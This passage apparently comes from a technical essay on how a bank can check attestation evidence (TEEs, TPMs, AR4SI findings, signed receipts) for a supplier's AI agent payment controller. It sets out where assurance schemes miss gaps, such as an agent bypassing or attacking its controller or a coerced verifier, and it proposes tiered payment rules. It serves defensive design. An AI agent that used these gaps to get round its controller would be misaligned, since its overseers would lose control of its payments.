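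| `runtime-opaque` | A TEE hides the memory from the operating system | Other programs cannot read the memory, but an administrator can | The limit and the key while in use |
| `storage-opaque` | Hardware-held keys encrypt stored secrets | Software-held keys encrypt them | A signing key saved to disk |
| `sourced-data` | Input comes from attested systems in good standing | Input comes from unattested systems | The supplier's order book |

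The remaining two findings cover the files on the machine and the identity of the individual device.

The bank can use the last row of the table to learn about the supplier's books, which a TEE around the controller does not protect. If the books are on an ordinary server, even a sound controller would get a warning for `sourced-data`.

Voit and colleagues also list which findings each type of hardware can support. A TPM, for example, can support `executables` but not `runtime-opaque`. They advise the relying party to reject any finding that the hardware cannot support, which protects the bank from a verifier that gives a TPM host the same grade as a confidential VM.

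An affirming `configuration` finding may mean only that the settings expose no known vulnerability. A payment limit of 50,000 euros is not a vulnerability, so the bank itself has to compare the policy's hash with the expected one. The `runtime-opaque` finding concerns access from outside the attested environment, so if the agent and the controller share a confidential VM, it can be affirming even though the agent could attack the controller from inside.

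AR4SI is unfinished, and the security considerations section of its May 2026 draft contains only placeholder text. But it is closer to use than Ganesan's levels, because *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message format for the findings, and Veraison's *ear* (2025), a software library, handles these messages.

### Where the mappings fail

None of the schemes ranks software-only, sidecar and TEE controllers in that order. The nearest equivalents are:

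| Arrangement | Ganesan | *InterSAGE* | OVERT | AR4SI `runtime-opaque` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library in the agent, key in its memory | AL0 | No tier, because the agent can reach the key | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | None |
| Sidecar with a SPIFFE identity | AL1 | Tier 1 or 2 | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | None, or a warning |
| Sidecar with its key in a TPM | AL2 | Closest to tier 2 | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | None |
| Controller in a TEE, agent outside | Between AL2 and AL3 | Tier 3 | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Affirming |
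| Agent and controller in one confidential VM | AL3 | Tier 3 | AAL-3 or AAL-4 | Affirming |

The OVERT column assumes that the controls are running and that someone signs the records. Its entry is the same in every row because the level then depends on who runs the notary and who assesses the supplier.

Ganesan's levels separate the first three rows by the key, not by the boundary between agent and controller, so a library with a workload identity would also get AL1. No level properly fits the fourth row, because its TEE protects only the controller and AL3 also requires the TEE to isolate the agent. Protecting the controller alone is enough for a bank that accepts orders only from it.

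The AR4SI warning fits a sidecar well because other programs can't read its memory but an administrator can. As with a SPIFFE identity, though, the bank can rely on this finding only if someone other than the supplier runs the cluster and reports the finding.

Two suppliers each have the top grade on one scale, but the bank should not rely on either, because each has a weakness that its grade doesn't reflect. Supplier A runs its controller as a library on an ordinary server, with an outside notary and an outside assessor, and reaches AAL-4. It can still change its limit between inspections. Supplier B runs its agent and controller in a confidential VM and reaches AL3, but nobody outside the company has read the controller's code. The hardware would accurately report the controller's measurement even if the controller had the wrong limit from the start.

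Key storage, isolation of the controller and independence of the assessor are separate dimensions, so the bank needs a minimum for each. If *g* is a supplier's grade and *r*(*x*) is the grade required for a payment of *x* euros, the rule is:

accept only if *g*ᵢ ≥ *r*ᵢ(*x*) for every dimension *i*

With an average, an excellent assessor could offset a key stored in an unprotected file. Averaging would also require ranking A against B, although each is better in some respect.

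None of the four scales covers complete mediation. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) partly addresses this. Its format works with a TPM, a confidential VM or software alone, and a receipt can be accompanied by the same kind of findings as in AR4SI. An optional field names the point at which the controller intercepts calls and states that the record covers only calls that pass through that point. From this field the bank can learn which calls the controller sees, but not whether the agent can bypass it. Errico's specification, too, lets a controller conform without disclosing to the bank where it runs.

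### A sample policy for the bank

The policy below assumes that the supplier may want to deceive the bank, and that the bank's payment service accepts automated orders only from keys it has registered. The thresholds and times are illustrative, and a real bank would base them on its own losses.

| | 50 euros (band: up to 100) | 4,800 euros (band: 100 to 5,000) | 500,000 euros (band: above 5,000) |
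|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the decision | Receipt signed with a registered key | Receipt signed with an attested key | Hardware quote for this order, a named person's signature on it and outside confirmation of the delivery |
| Evidence about the controller | None | Approved controller and policy in a TEE | The same, in a data centre the bank accepts |
| Findings that must be affirming | None | `hardware`, `executables`, `configuration`, `runtime-opaque` | The same, plus the identity of the device |
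| Freshness | Receipt no more than 10 minutes old | Decision within 2 minutes of the bank's nonce; verifier's result no more than 24 hours old | Quote, result and approval all within 15 minutes of the nonce |
| If evidence is missing | Ask a person at the supplier to confirm | Hold for a day and request new evidence, then refuse | Refuse |
| If the platform is revoked | Reject keys that depended on it; accept a newly registered software key | Hold until the supplier registers a controller on another platform | Refuse, and review earlier payments |

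At 50 euros, fraud would cost the bank less than checking every small customer's hardware. The receipt still has to cover the amount, the payee and an order number.

At 4,800 euros, the bank wants proof that the supplier's rules were applied, including rules the bank cannot re-check. Neither of Ganesan's upper levels matches this requirement. AL2 would accept a TPM host whose administrator can get false approvals signed, and AL3 would exclude a supplier that protects its controller but runs its agent elsewhere. The bank therefore asks for individual findings instead of a level, and names the controller and policy it accepts. If the controller saves its signing key to disk, the bank also needs an affirming result for `storage-opaque`.

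The supplier's current controller would refuse an order for 500,000 euros. To send one, the supplier needs an approved policy under which the controller escalates large orders to a person. Ganesan's design shows how the bank could check that this escalation happened. The authenticator sends a summary of the exact action to the person's own device, and the person signs a hash that covers only that action. He warns that people who get too many such requests may approve them without reading them carefully, which is a reason to reserve them for large payments.

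At this amount, the bank also needs to read the `executables` finding more strictly, and it could require a value of 2 for the largest payments. A value of 2 means that only approved programs loaded during and after startup, while a value of 3 covers only startup. Both values are in the affirming tier, so a policy that checks only the tier would treat them the same.

### Checking an order against the policy

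For the invoice of 4,800 euros, the bank can combine a verifier's recent result with a new signature from the controller. Voit and colleagues describe the exchange, which here would work as follows:

1. A verifier examines the controller once a day and gives it a signed result. The result contains the findings and identifies the controller's key.
2. The bank sends a nonce with its request for the order.
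3. The controller signs the order, its decision, the nonce and a hash of the verifier's result, and sends everything to the bank.
4. The bank checks the nonce, the hash and both signatures. If any check fails, or the result is too old, the bank proceeds as if the verifier had found nothing.
5. The bank discards findings that the platform cannot support or that it doesn't accept from this verifier, then compares the rest with its policy.
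6. It checks the policy's hash, its list of revoked platforms and the order number. If everything is in order, it pays.

This way the bank doesn't have to wait for the verifier on every payment, but it relies on a result that may be almost a day old. Voit and colleagues set no maximum age, so the bank has to choose one.

Ganesan adds a check to the last step. Each signature includes a counter that must always increase. If the counter doesn't increase, someone may have copied the key, so the service revokes it.

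The policy also has to name the verifiers it accepts. MITRE's *CRAF Annex C Threat Model* (2026) includes an adversary that has compromised or coerced a verification service run by a cloud company or hardware vendor. Such a service could issue valid-looking results for the wrong machine. For a transaction of 500,000 euros, the bank could run the verifier itself or require matching results from two companies.

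### Missing evidence, revocation and split payments

AR4SI has separate values for a verifier malfunction (−1), evidence the verifier does not understand (1) and evidence that fails its cryptographic checks (99). The bank might try again after a malfunction and investigate after a failed check. It should not pay in either case, because if missing evidence got better treatment than bad evidence, a supplier with an altered controller would send none.

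A small supplier without a TEE can still pay an invoice of 4,800 euros by having a person approve the payment through the bank's ordinary website. This identifies someone who authorized the exact payment, but it gives the bank no evidence about the controller.

To act on a revocation, the bank must know which of its registered keys depended on the revoked platform. It therefore has to record the processor type, firmware version and device identity when it registers a key, because a level such as AL3 would not be enough. Voit and colleagues likewise recommend that relying parties require evidence of the platform type. When a revocation arrives, the bank suspends the affected keys for payments of every size, because a thief could also use them for orders of 50 euros. Payments made before the revocation may be fraudulent too, so the bank reviews them back to the earliest date on which the attack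 was possible.

Thresholds also encourage people to split payments. A supplier could move 500,000 euros in 105 orders of no more than 4,800 euros, or in 10,000 orders of 50, without meeting the strictest requirements. The bank should therefore limit each supplier's daily total in the two lower bands, for example to 500 and 25,000 euros, and apply the next band's rules to anything above those limits, using totals it can keep itself.
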